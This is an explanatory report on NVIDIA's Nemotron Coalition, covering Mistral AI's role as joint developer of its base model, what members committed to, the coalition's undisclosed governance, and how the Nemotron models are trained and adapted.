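# Mistral AI and NVIDIA's Nemotron Coalition

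## Mistral, NVIDIA and the announcement of 16 March 2026

The Nemotron Coalition is a group of AI companies that NVIDIA, the American chipmaker, assembled in March 2026 to help it build open AI models, which others can download and run themselves. Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, was one of the eight founding members and the only one to agree to develop the coalition's first model jointly with NVIDIA. On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA announced that the first model in the resulting family, Nemotron 4 Super, would come out in early 2027.

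### The two companies

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Mensch, the chief executive, came from Google DeepMind, and the other two came from Meta. They released their first model, Mistral 7B, that September by posting only a download link, and free downloads have been central to the company's reputation since.

Mistral earns nothing from a download itself, so it sells related products and services. Customers can use its models over the internet for a price per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They can also buy Studio, a platform for building and running AI applications; Forge, for training custom models; and Vibe, an AI agent for long tasks. More recently, Mistral has also begun to sell computing power. Microsoft agreed in July 2026 to use some of its capacity, as The Decoder reported in *Microsoft and Mistral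 strike multi-billion-dollar deal to build AI infrastructure across Europe*.

Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* reports that by September 2026 the company was operating in 20 countries and had more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC. In the same post, Mistral announced that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. The round nearly doubled its valuation, according to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026). Samsung led the round, and NVIDIA, already a shareholder, took part.

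The word "sovereign" in that title refers to Mistral's main selling point. Sovereign AI is AI that a country or organisation can run and control without depending on a foreign provider, though people disagree about how much independence that takes. Mistral AI defines it as control over data, models, computing and the systems in daily use. Mensch has also made a political case for it, arguing before France's National Assembly in May 2026 against the country becoming a "vassal state" of the United States, including through foreign AI in its armed forces.

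NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, nearly five times investors' valuation of Mistral. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), about 93% of that came from data centres, meaning the equipment that AI developers and cloud companies use to train and run models. NVIDIA also rents out computing for AI training under the name DGX Cloud. Jensen Huang, the founder who presented the coalition as chief executive, has since stepped down, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, is standing in.

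GTC is NVIDIA's conference, where it presents new products. The 2026 edition in San Jose ran from 16 to 19 March with about 1,000 sessions and 2,000 speakers. NVIDIA holds smaller editions elsewhere, including in Berlin in October 2026 and Washington in December.

Nemotron is NVIDIA's family of open AI models. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) lists language models, datasets and "recipes" under the name. Recipes are instructions that other developers can follow to train their own models. NVIDIA can afford to give all this away because it sells hardware, which anyone who downloads a model needs to run it.

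### Open models, from the point of view of a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft discharge letters from patient records, but its lawyers insist that the records stay in the building. The hospital can't use a model that exists only on a vendor's servers, so it needs its own copy.

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. A model is open-weight when its developer publishes the file of numbers. The hospital can copy that file to its own machines and run the model without a network connection. Mistral's models already reach customers this way. The Decoder described an arrangement with Microsoft that lets companies run them on their own premises or completely offline, with healthcare among the intended markets.

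The licence determines what the hospital may do with the file. Companies, including Mistral, often describe a downloadable model as "open source". Stricter definitions require a free licence, the code, and information about the training data, as well as the weights.

The numbers in the file come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model a vast amount of text and has it predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, software adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. Pretraining is usually the most expensive stage and produces a base model.

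A base model would not suit the hospital, because it has only been trained to continue text plausibly. Someone who typed in a request for a discharge letter might get back a second request, or a page that reads like a medical textbook. In post-training, the developer trains the base model further, for instance on examples of good answers or by rewarding correct solutions to problems, until it works as an assistant, a step-by-step reasoner or an agent that can operate other software.

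Mistral's Ministral 3 models, from December 2025, illustrate the difference. They come in three sizes, and NVIDIA lists Base, Instruct and Reasoning variants. Our hospital would most likely take an Instruct model and post-train it a little more on its own old letters, so that the drafts follow the house style. A national health service with engineers to spare might prefer to start from the Base model. The distinction matters for the coalition because the first model Mistral and NVIDIA committed to building together is a base model. It is meant for people who build models, and the hospital would probably use it only after somebody else had post-trained it.

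Inference means running a finished model to produce answers. The hospital pays for it every time a doctor asks for a letter, unlike pretraining, which happens once and at someone else's expense. The model produces the letter one token at a time, and each token requires a round of arithmetic. A conventional, "dense" model uses every parameter in every round.

A mixture of experts reduces the computation needed for each token. The developer splits much of the network into many parallel sub-networks, the "experts", and adds a small component that sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. Mistral Large 3, which NVIDIA used to explain the idea in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active.

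Mistral Small 4, which Mistral released on the day the coalition launched, is closer to what a hospital might be able to run. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) lists 128 experts, four of which are active for each token, and 119 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active. The active share is higher for parameters (about 5%) than for experts (about 3%) because some parts of the network process every token. A common rule of thumb is two operations per active parameter per token, which gives roughly 12 billion operations for each token of a discharge letter, compared with 238 billion for a dense model of the same total size.

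The model runs at something like the speed of a small one but needs as much memory as a big one, because each new token may need a different four experts. The hospital therefore has to keep all 119 billion parameters loaded, which takes 119 gigabytes at one byte each. Mistral AI lists four NVIDIA HGX H100s, two HGX H200s or one DGX B200 as the minimum hardware. Other makers' chips can run some of the free software that supports the model, but everything on Mistral's list comes from NVIDIA, so a hospital that no longer relies on a distant AI vendor may still depend on a single hardware supplier.

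### Three announcements in one day

Three separate pieces of news about Mistral came out on 16 March 2026. Press reports tended to conflate them, understandably, since all three involved both Mistral and NVIDIA.

The coalition was NVIDIA's announcement. In its founding release NVIDIA (2026) named eight members:

- Black Forest Labs, which makes image and video models
- Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor
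- LangChain, which supplies software for building AI agents
- Mistral AI
- Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine
- Reflection AI, an American developer of open models
- Sarvam, an Indian company that works on models for India's languages
- Thinking Machines Lab, the company of Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's technology chief

Under the plan in the release, Mistral and NVIDIA develop a base model together and train it on DGX Cloud. Coalition members then contribute data, tests and specialist knowledge to its post-training and further development. NVIDIA promised to share the model openly and build the Nemotron 4 family on it. Mensch said in the release that Mistral would take "a leading role in training and advancing frontier models at scale".

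The coalition had eight founding members. By June 2026 NVIDIA was also describing H Company, a French developer of AI agents, as part of the coalition, and in December it added cybersecurity partners.

NVIDIA's own account of the day is not quite consistent about the coalition's scope. In its live coverage of Huang's keynote, NVIDIA (2026) presented the coalition as rallying partners around six families of models, including Nemotron and others for robots, self-driving cars, biology and the weather. The founding release describes only one definite project, the base model for Nemotron 4, and links Mistral to that project. The release is the better guide to what Mistral agreed to, and the six families seem more like a way of fitting the news into a long keynote.

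Mistral announced a partnership with NVIDIA alone. Its post on X, which TestingCatalog quoted in *Mistral and Nvidia join forces to co-develop open-source models* (2026), described a "strategic partnership" to develop frontier open-source models. Mistral would contribute its model architecture and range of AI products, and NVIDIA would contribute its computing infrastructure and development tools. The trade publication IT Digest, in *Mistral AI and NVIDIA Partner to Accelerate Open Frontier Models*, also listed NVIDIA's tools for generating synthetic data (training text that a model writes), and treated the coalition as a related but broader effort.

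It is unclear how far this partnership differs from the coalition's first project. The post on X mentions neither Nemotron nor any other member, and it refers to "models" in the plural, whereas the founding release describes a single base model. The two companies may plan more joint work outside the coalition, but the post could equally be Mistral's description of the same project, with more emphasis on its own role. The coalition's base model is the only joint model that either company identified that day, and the post included no dates or sums of money. This is too little evidence to conclude that Mistral has a second, separate programme of joint models.

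The release of Mistral Small 4 was the only one of the three to deliver a finished product. Mistral made the model itself and published it under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence. The coalition had no part in it, because Mistral had finished the model by the day NVIDIA launched the group. Mistral is partly responsible for the confusion about this, because it also wrote in the release post that it was "proud to join" the coalition as a founding member. NVIDIA also offered Small 4 from the first day as a NIM, its software container for running a model on NVIDIA chips.

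TestingCatalog's article shows how the separate pieces of news get mixed together. Its headline is about joint development, and the text moves from the coalition to Small 4 and its technical details, then to the post on X, and ends by describing a "distribution and infrastructure deal". The facts are accurate enough, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that Small 4 was the coalition's first product, or that the coalition's model was already out.

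On 16 March the hospital could download Small 4 from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models (which NVIDIA agreed to buy that August), and start testing it on old records. The coalition's base model was still a plan, and NVIDIA gave no release date for it.

Earlier collaborations add to the confusion. The two companies worked together on a model called Mistral NeMo in 2024. In December 2025, NVIDIA published a post headed "NVIDIA Partners With Mistral AI to Accelerate New Family of Open Models", which could be mistaken for the March announcement but concerned the Mistral 3 family. Mistral developed those models, and the two companies tuned them to run well on NVIDIA's hardware. The collaboration on the March 2026 base model goes further, because NVIDIA helps develop the model and then builds its own product line on it.

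What did Mistral commit to on 16 March, beyond releasing a model it had already finished? How does the arrangement affect its position as a supplier of open models and of the computing behind them? Mistral AI tells customers that they are "never locked into a single vendor's roadmap, pricing or availability", but its own data centres are full of NVIDIA's chips.

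## What membership of the coalition commits a company to

Membership of the Nemotron Coalition commits a company to very little that an outsider can check. The main evidence is NVIDIA's founding release, and under its wording a member could contribute nothing without breaking a promise. Mistral took on more than the other members, as joint developer of the first model.

### "Will contribute" and "may contribute"

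When explaining the first project in the release, NVIDIA wrote that members "will contribute data, evaluations and domain expertise" to the post-training and later development of the base model. A few paragraphs later, when introducing the companies, it wrote only that they "may contribute their unique expertise", giving data, evaluation frameworks, research and experts as examples.

The "will" sentence is a forecast about the group. It would come true if three or four of the eight companies supplied something useful and the rest only lent their names. The "may" sentence describes what any one member could contribute, so it would still be true if a company contributed nothing. The wording suggests that NVIDIA expected contributions from the coalition as a whole but wasn't prepared to say that every member would make one, though whoever drafted the release may just have varied the verb. Either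 way, if Black Forest Labs had supplied nothing by December 2026, it would not have broken any commitment in the release.

The "may" list is also longer. It includes research and experts, and for a start-up, lending a good researcher for six months is a much bigger sacrifice than sharing a copy of a test set. That might be why NVIDIA chose the weaker verb for these contributions.

ITPro's *Nvidia targets open source interoperability with new model coalitions, agentic frameworks* (2026) omits this distinction, stating that each participating member will contribute its "unique expertise". That phrase comes from the "may" sentence, which describes only a possible contribution.

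NVIDIA also wrote that members would continue to advance their own models and platforms, and they have. In July 2026, for example, Thinking Machines Lab released its own open-weight model, Inkling (Wheatley, 2026, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access*). Anyone choosing an open model to build on could now compare Inkling with NVIDIA's Nemotron models, so membership evidently doesn't require a company to avoid competing with NVIDIA.

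### The legal notice

One of the two pieces of legal text at the end of the release labels much of the announcement "forward-looking". American securities law shields companies from some investor lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided they identify the forecasts and warn about the risks. NVIDIA's list of forecasts includes its expectations about arrangements with "collaborators and partners", which would cover what Mistral and the other members will do.

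NVIDIA also wrote that its statements about products are not "a commitment, promise, or legal obligation", that it alone decides on their development, release and timing, and that it accepts no liability for delay or failure to deliver them. The shared base model and Nemotron 4 were unfinished in March, so a developer who planned a product around them would have no claim under the release if NVIDIA cancelled them.

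NVIDIA routinely publishes notices like this. Its live coverage of its June 2026 conference in Taipei refers readers to one about software products under items as different as robot training and tools for live television. This one therefore doesn't suggest that NVIDIA is having second thoughts. It governs what readers and investors can expect from NVIDIA, not Mistral's rights, and a private contract could still give Mistral a say over when the joint model comes out.

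### What the eight founders offered

The release also contains a statement from each member's chief executive and a brief note from NVIDIA on what it expected that company to contribute. The table lists both, from the most specific offer to the least. The ranking is based on the executives' statements and on how easily an outsider could later tell whether the company had delivered.

| Member | What its chief executive offered | What NVIDIA expected |
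|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Real-world performance requirements and evaluation datasets | The same |
| LangChain | An agent harness for the models, rigorous evaluation, and tools for observing how agents behave | Expertise in reliable tool use and long chains of reasoning |
| Mistral AI | A leading role in training and advancing large models | Ability to develop frontier models, including efficient and customisable ones |
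| Perplexity | Expertise in developing frontier models | Accessible, high-performing AI systems |
| Sarvam | "Support" for models that put voice first, cover many languages and understand local culture | Development of sovereign AI for languages |
| Black Forest Labs | No particular contribution, but a general case for independent partners working together | Multimodal capabilities, such as handling images |
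| Reflection AI | Joining in order to build open and safe frontier models | Work on dependable open systems |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Support for the coalition's mission | Collaboration on data |

Cursor's offer is the clearest: an evaluation dataset, which is a collection of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. For a coding model, a task might be a real bug, together with tests that pass only once the model has fixed it. Developers run each new version of the model on all the tasks and compare the scores. Cursor sees every day what programmers ask of AI and where it fails, so its tasks could be closer to real work than the puzzles in many public benchmarks.

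LangChain's harness is the software around a model that turns it into an agent. It gives the model a task, runs the tools the model calls for, feeds back the results and tracks progress. The observation tools record those steps so developers can see where an agent went wrong. This offer is concrete, but it is close to LangChain's ordinary business, and the harness stays outside the model. In June NVIDIA listed LangChain's Deep Agents among the harnesses that supported its new Nemotron 3 models, which is some sign that LangChain is delivering on the offer.

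For the companies lower in the table, it is hard to say what would count as keeping the pledge. Perplexity's "expertise" could mean anything from a few phone calls to a team of engineers working on the model for months. Sarvam at least described the models it wanted to see, and an outsider could test the result in Hindi or Tamil, but couldn't tell from a good score whether Sarvam had contributed. NVIDIA expected Thinking Machines Lab to collaborate on data, but Mira Murati said only that her company was "keen to support" the mission.

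Even Cursor and LangChain gave no quantities, dates or licences. Prime Intellect, which joined later, made a fuller pledge. It offered its collection of more than 2,500 reinforcement-learning environments (Prime Intellect, 2026). Each environment is a practice setting for a model, with a task, the tools to attempt it and an automatic score that the training software uses to reward successful attempts. The collection covers software engineering, web browsing, mathematics, science, cybersecurity and other areas. Prime Intellect also promised to release everything it contributes under one of two named open licences, alongside the Nemotron releases.

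Prime Intellect could be held to that pledge, but it is less generous than the number makes it look. The environments were already open and had more than 400 contributors before the company joined the coalition. Prime Intellect also sells hosted training, and it invited companies to use that service to adapt Nemotron models to their own work. Its promise to build more environments for Nemotron is newer, but the company didn't say how many.

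### Why Mistral's position is different

Mensch's words alone would put Mistral somewhere in the middle of the table, because a "leading role" in training is vague and NVIDIA could have one too. NVIDIA's description of the project as a base model "codeveloped by Mistral AI and NVIDIA" suggests a larger commitment.

In NVIDIA's release, Mistral is the only member with a role in designing and pretraining the base model. Several others could have been candidates, since Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab develop their own models and Perplexity offered expertise in this kind of work, but NVIDIA gave them a part only after the base model exists.

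Mistral's commitment is therefore easier to test. If NVIDIA released Nemotron 4 and Sarvam had supplied nothing, few people would notice, and the sentence about what members "may" contribute would still be accurate. If Mistral had played no real part in building the base model, NVIDIA's central claim about the project would have been wrong, and Mistral would have to explain this to customers who had read that it was helping to build the model "from the ground up".

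"Codeveloped" could describe an equal partnership with a joint research team, or an arrangement in which Mistral supplies a design and some advice while NVIDIA's engineers do most of the work. NVIDIA gave no figures for staff or money in the release and didn't explain who decides when the two companies disagree. In June, when it introduced the next group of members, NVIDIA wrote of the "collaborative development" of the model and didn't mention Mistral in that passage. This may just be shorthand in a two-paragraph notice, but it leaves the March announcements as the main evidence for Mistral's special status.

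### Terms that are not public

NVIDIA does not appear to have published any rules for the coalition, in March or since. NVIDIA's open-source page lists the members under the heading "Committed to Collaboration", with one line about building open language models together on DGX Cloud, and gives no terms. For the points that a company's lawyers would normally ask about first, the public record looks like this:

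- There is no public charter or membership agreement.
- NVIDIA has named no board, committee or voting procedure. It announces new members itself, so it presumably chooses them too.
- The members are to share "compute", and the training runs on NVIDIA's own cloud service. NVIDIA has not explained who pays for it, whether members pay a fee or whether any of them receives money.
- There is no stated minimum contribution, and the "may" sentence suggests that there isn't one.
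- NVIDIA has published no exclusivity rule, and members' conduct points the other way. Black Forest Labs, for instance, also belongs to the Cosmos Coalition, a separate NVIDIA group for models of the physical world.
- NVIDIA promised to share the resulting model openly, and it owns the Nemotron trademark. It has not made public who holds the rights to the model's design, the training code or the data that members hand over.
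- There is no published procedure for leaving.

Even if a member is free to leave, doing so could be awkward in practice, because it can stop sending data but can't easily take back what it has already sent. Once developers have trained a model on a dataset, the data's influence is spread across billions of parameters, and the only sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without that data.

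Private agreements probably answer some of these questions. NVIDIA and Mistral very likely have a contract, since two companies are unlikely to pool model designs, code and a large training cluster without one. A company that promised only general support may have signed something much shorter, or nothing beyond permission to use its name. Outsiders, including Mistral's customers, can't tell what each company signed. Those customers might reasonably want to know whether Mistral has promised some of its best researchers to another company's product.

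Some AI industry bodies do publish their rules. LF AI & Data, a branch of the non-profit Linux Foundation, hosts open AI software projects and has a public charter. Companies join as Premier or General members, and non-profit organisations can join as Associate members. Each Premier member appoints a representative to the governing board, General members elect representatives as a group, and the board approves the budget. The charter also contains an intellectual property policy. So a company can find out before joining how much influence it will have and on what terms others may use its work.

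On the page where it lists the coalition, NVIDIA also describes its support for open-source foundations, which includes money and seats on governing boards.

The comparison is a little unfair, because a foundation looks after software that many companies depend on and needs rules to stop any one of them from taking over. The coalition's first job is to help with a base model for NVIDIA's own model family. A loose arrangement under NVIDIA's direction may work well for that, and it probably made it easier to sign up eight companies in time for a conference. But "member" then means something closer to "contributor", and membership alone gives Mistral no visible vote on what Nemotron 4 becomes. Any influence Mistral has would come from its work on the base model and from whatever contract covers that work.

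### New members since March

On 4 June 2026 NVIDIA announced that four more companies were joining, which brought the total to twelve:

- H Company, whose agents operate a computer as a person would
- NAVER Cloud, part of the South Korean internet group Naver
- Nous Research, an American developer of open models
- Prime Intellect, with its training environments

NVIDIA wrote that the companies "will contribute", without the earlier "may". It also added training environments to the contributions it expected. The terms otherwise look no firmer than in March. H Company's *Nemotron Coalition* (2026) describes the general aims but names no particular contribution. The company's chief executive, Gautier Cloix, stressed its hope of faster progress on its own open models.

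NAVER Cloud is a better example of what a company can gain from a close relationship with NVIDIA. Three days before the membership announcement, NVIDIA reported that NAVER Cloud had received early access to Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large open model, and was training its own next model with the same architecture and with Nemotron datasets. The early access came before membership, so it can't simply have been a benefit of joining, but it suggests that members receive help as well as contribute it, and that their own products can gain from it.

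NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra on the day the four companies joined, and said it came "with contributions from the Nemotron Coalition". This is the earliest sign that members had supplied something, less than three months after the coalition's launch and for a model that the founding release hadn't mentioned. On 1 December NVIDIA credited the coalition's data and expertise again, this time for Nemotron 4. These statements are decent evidence that members do contribute, because NVIDIA would be taking a foolish risk if it thanked eleven or twelve companies for nothing. But they credit the coalition as a group, so they don't show whether two members did the work or all of them.

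IT之家's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December announcement, identifies the new cybersecurity partners as ReversingLabs, which analyses malicious software, and Veracode, which tests programs for security flaws. It also lists the data and AI company Databricks and the security firm CrowdStrike among the participants in Nemotron 4, but does not describe them as new.

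It is unclear when Databricks and CrowdStrike joined. Neither was on NVIDIA's list of twelve members in mid-August 2026, so they probably joined between then and the end of November, assuming NVIDIA kept the list up to date. CrowdStrike already had other ties to NVIDIA. It was adopting Nemotron 3 Ultra for its own products in June, and it belongs to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of over 120 organisations that NVIDIA lists separately from the coalition. Because these groups overlap and NVIDIA uses "partners" and "members" rather loosely, it's hard to be sure that all four companies have the same status as Mistral. If they do, and if no company has left, the coalition now has sixteen members.

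### What has happened to the founders

No founding member seems to have announced that it is leaving. Ownership within the group has changed, though, and NVIDIA may end up with a larger stake in two fellow members.

In September 2026 Thinking Machines Lab was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from NVIDIA, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*. A month later NVIDIA was in early talks either to buy Reflection AI or to add to its $800 million stake in the company. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* that one option was an "acqui-hire", in which NVIDIA would take on Reflection's staff and technology without a lengthy review of the deal. Robin Rombach of Black Forest Labs praised the coalition as a collaboration "between independent partners", but a purchase would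 make one of those partners part of NVIDIA.

In April 2026, a month after joining the coalition, Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August, as The Next Web reported in *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. Cursor's team will now help develop Grok, SpaceX's own family of models. Sunil (2026) reported in *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI* that the two companies had already trained Grok 4.5 together, using "trillions of tokens of Cursor data".

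Cursor, the founder with the most specific pledge, therefore now belongs to a company with its own models to promote. It could still take part in the coalition. It promised NVIDIA evaluation data, and a company can supply a test set to one developer while giving another a huge amount of training data. Cursor also kept its name, and its customers would still benefit from a good open coding model that they could run cheaply. But SpaceX has an obvious interest in keeping Cursor's best data for Grok, and NVIDIA has published nothing that would prevent this.

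It is unclear whether Cursor still takes part. Cursor didn't mention the coalition when it announced the sale. NVIDIA still listed Cursor as a member the day after the deal closed, but the page may not have been updated yet. The December list in IT之家 leaves Cursor out, but that list is partial and also omits LangChain, Sarvam and most of the other founders.

Cursor's formal contract with OpenAI provided for notice before OpenAI stopped supplying its models. On 28 August, two weeks after Cursor's sale, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the supply and proposed 12 November as the final day, which gave Cursor's users 76 days to prepare. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that this was the longest notice the contract allowed, and that OpenAI wanted developers to keep access for as long as possible. By contrast, no rule that the companies involved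 in the coalition have made public would require them to tell anyone if Cursor stopped supplying it with evaluation data, or had already done so in August.

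## How the shared base model is made, and where it stands

Mistral and NVIDIA do not appear to have released the base model they agreed to build together. So far NVIDIA has only previewed Nemotron 4, the model family that is supposed to be built on it. Since March, NVIDIA has said a fair amount about the models' expected speed but very little about Mistral's work on them.

Under the plan, Mistral and NVIDIA pretrain the model, the other members help with post-training, and NVIDIA uses the result in products that other organisations adapt. The two companies have pretrained a model together once before, and they published much more about that one.

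### Mistral NeMo 12B, the 2024 precedent

In July 2024 the two companies released Mistral NeMo 12B, a dense model with 12 billion parameters. According to NVIDIA's *Power Text-Generation Applications with Mistral NeMo 12B Running on a Single GPU*, the model was trained on Mistral's proprietary dataset, which contained a large proportion of code and multilingual text. NVIDIA supplied 3,072 H100 chips on DGX Cloud and the training software, Megatron-LM, and engineers from both companies worked on efficiency, as Briski explained in *Mistral AI and NVIDIA Unveil Mistral NeMo 12B*.

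Even a model this small doesn't fit on one chip during training. Running it takes about 12 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, which a good gaming card can hold. Training usually takes around 16 bytes per parameter, or roughly 192 gigabytes, because the software also stores the adjustments it is about to make and a record of earlier ones. Each of these H100s had 80 gigabytes. Megatron-LM can split a model across several chips and train many such split copies at once, each on different text. After every step the copies pool their adjustments, so they stay identical. The software also saves the state of the run at intervals, since a few of 3,072 chips are bound to fail along the way.

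NVIDIA published scores that put the model ahead of Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3 8B on eight of nine benchmarks. The exception was MMLU, a broad exam-style test, on which Gemma scored 71.5% and the model scored 68.0%. The model was also a third larger than Gemma and 50% larger than Llama.

Mistral suggested the model as an easy replacement for Mistral 7B, according to Data Phoenix's *Mistral AI and NVIDIA announced Mistral NeMo*. NVIDIA packaged it as a NIM with technical support, and used it to show customers how to adapt a model with its NeMo tools. NVIDIA also published the base model separately, and its *Mistral-NeMo-12B-Base* describes the model as "trained jointly by NVIDIA and Mistral AI". The post-trained version appears on NVIDIA's site under the publisher name "nv-mistralai". Under the Apache 2.0 licence, anyone else could also use and sell the model.

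In 2024 the division of labour was clear, both companies had their names on the product, and developers could download the base model by itself, but none of this is certain to happen again.

### Pretraining: Mistral and NVIDIA

For the 2026 model, NVIDIA promised only to combine "the AI expertise and technology of both companies" and to train on DGX Cloud. Mistral was a little more specific in March, listing its model architecture as its contribution. An architecture is the design of the network, including how many layers it has, what each layer does, and how tokens reach the experts. In 2024, NVIDIA had credited Mistral mainly with data.

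Neither company has explained whether the joint model follows NVIDIA's distinctive architecture, Mistral's or a mixture, or who had the final say. Most language models rely on attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a reference page on the Nemotron family, explains that Nemotron 3 models replace most attention layers with Mamba-2 layers. A Mamba layer keeps a running summary of the text, so doubling the length only doubles the work. It is worse at finding a particular fact in a long document, so NVIDIA keeps some attention layers.

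NVIDIA promotes Nemotron partly on the openness of its training data, and by August 2026 it had published more than 10 trillion tokens of pretraining text. Mistral kept its dataset for the 2024 model private. The two policies don't strictly conflict, because NVIDIA promises to release only "much of" its training data pipeline. But if Mistral contributed private data to the new model, customers who chose Nemotron so they could inspect its training data would not be able to see that part.

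Nobody has said publicly who pays, but the cost of training can be estimated. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, with two to run the model and about four to work out the adjustments. Dotson (2026) reports in *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems* that Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an NVIDIA model from October, has 12 billion active parameters and learned from about 26 trillion tokens. Its training would therefore have taken roughly 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. If an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour, the 3,072 chips that trained Mistral NeMo would need about 18 days to do this, and the run would cost around $4 million. Training a model with 55 billion active parameters, like NVIDIA's largest so far, on the same amount of text would take 81 days and cost about $18 million.

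Experiments, failed runs and salaries would add a great deal to the $18 million, but NVIDIA takes in far more than that in an average hour, and Mistral could afford it too. What the payer gets in return matters more than the sum, and that would be in a contract that neither company has published. NVIDIA owns DGX Cloud, so any part of the computing bill that Mistral pays goes to NVIDIA.

### Post-training: the other members

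NVIDIA has not said how it will post-train Nemotron 4, but its published method for Nemotron 3 Ultra, the large model it released in June, is a reasonable guide to where members' contributions could go.

The simplest contribution is a set of worked examples that the model learns to imitate. NVIDIA released 10 million new ones with Ultra. A step-by-step record of an agent completing a task can also serve as an example. *Nvidia Unveils Nemotron 4* (Faisal, 2026) lists these "agent traces" among the coalition partners' contributions, along with datasets and training environments.

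Environments like Prime Intellect's matter in the next step, reinforcement learning. For Ultra, NVIDIA first trained more than ten specialist "teacher" models, each in a different field. Ultra then attempted tasks from all these fields, and the teacher for each field scored the attempts. NVIDIA adjusted Ultra according to the scores, trained new teachers from the improved version, and repeated the process. A member with unusually good data on one subject could in principle improve a single teacher, and the main model would gain some of that skill without being trained on the data.

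A developer normally has to keep tests out of training, because a model that has practised on the questions will score well whether or not it can do anything else. If Cursor has supplied its evaluation tasks, for example, NVIDIA can use them to train a model or to choose between two versions of one, but it can't trust the score if it uses the same tasks for both.

NVIDIA presumably makes these choices, because it owns the product and its staff developed the method. It has not said whether Mistral has a vote on post-training or only works on the base model. Members seem to pay to prepare their own contributions, though NVIDIA may be paying some of them. So far, credit has gone to the coalition as a whole.

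### From one base model to three products

On 1 December NVIDIA said the Nemotron 4 family would have three sizes. IT之家 describes Super as the model for agents' ordinary work, Ultra as the model for harder tasks, and Lightning as a cheap option for routine ones. All three handle images as well as text.

This makes the March plan harder to interpret, because NVIDIA promised one base model that would "underpin" the whole family, and a single base model has a single size. NVIDIA could shrink it, and has already made the 74-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Bolt from the 120-billion-parameter Super VL. Or NVIDIA could pretrain each size separately and reuse only the design, data and methods from the joint project. In that case, Super might be based directly on the model that Mistral worked on, and the other two related to it less closely. NVIDIA has not said which size the joint base model is.

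Several NVIDIA employees expected the largest Nemotron 4 model to have at least 1 trillion parameters, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on reporting by The Information. That would be nearly twice the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra, but NVIDIA did not confirm the figure.

At this stage NVIDIA decides almost everything. It will presumably pay for the work too, and customers will see its brand on the result.

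### Adaptation by outsiders

Once the weights are released, anyone with suitable hardware can change them, at their own expense and for their own purposes. The hospital that wanted discharge letters in its house style would adapt the model at this stage. The cheapest method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones that modify their effect, so it needs only a modest number of chips.

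Nemotron 3.5 Super VL gives an idea of what to expect. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Scale AI, Ramp and AI21 post-trained it for specialised work, cutting inference costs to a fortieth in one case and raising accuracy by 40% in another. These are selected successes, and a company's gain depends heavily on what it was using before. *Extending Nemotron 3.5 Super 120B VL with Agentic Web Development Capabilities* (Klagges and Endres, 2026) describes similar work at the consultancy TNG. It came out on the day NVIDIA launched the model, so TNG evidently had the weights early.

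Briski names about twenty companies that help others adapt Nemotron, including the coalition member Prime Intellect. Mistral isn't on the list, although it sells custom training through Forge.

### What NVIDIA released while the coalition was at work

NVIDIA steadily released other Nemotron models during 2026. The table lists the main ones, with total and active parameters for mixture-of-experts models. The most recent is a speech model, which Dotson (2026) reported on 28 October in *Nvidia releases all-in-one adaptable Nemotron 3.5 audio transcription and translation model*.

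| 2026 | Model | Parameters | Known coalition involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion, 12 billion active | None known |
| April | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 30 billion, 3 billion active | None known |
| June | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion, 55 billion active | NVIDIA credits contributions from the coalition |
| June | Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety and a speech recognition model | 4 billion and 0.6 billion | None known |
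| August | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 30 billion, 3 billion active | None known |
| October | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 billion, 12 billion active | Built "in collaboration with" the coalition, according to Dotson |
| October | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 74 billion, 9 billion active | Indirect, since it is based on Super VL |
| October | Nemotron 3.5 transcription and translation model | Not given here | None known |
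| Mid-December (planned) | Nemotron 3.5 Decision | 8 billion | None known |

Coalition work therefore went into at least two models before Nemotron 4. The coalition's contribution to Ultra must have been limited, because the newest code in Ultra's pretraining data dates from September 2025, more than five months before the coalition launched. Pretraining a model of that size takes months, so most of it was probably finished by the launch. Unless some members had quietly started earlier, their help most likely went into post-training or testing.

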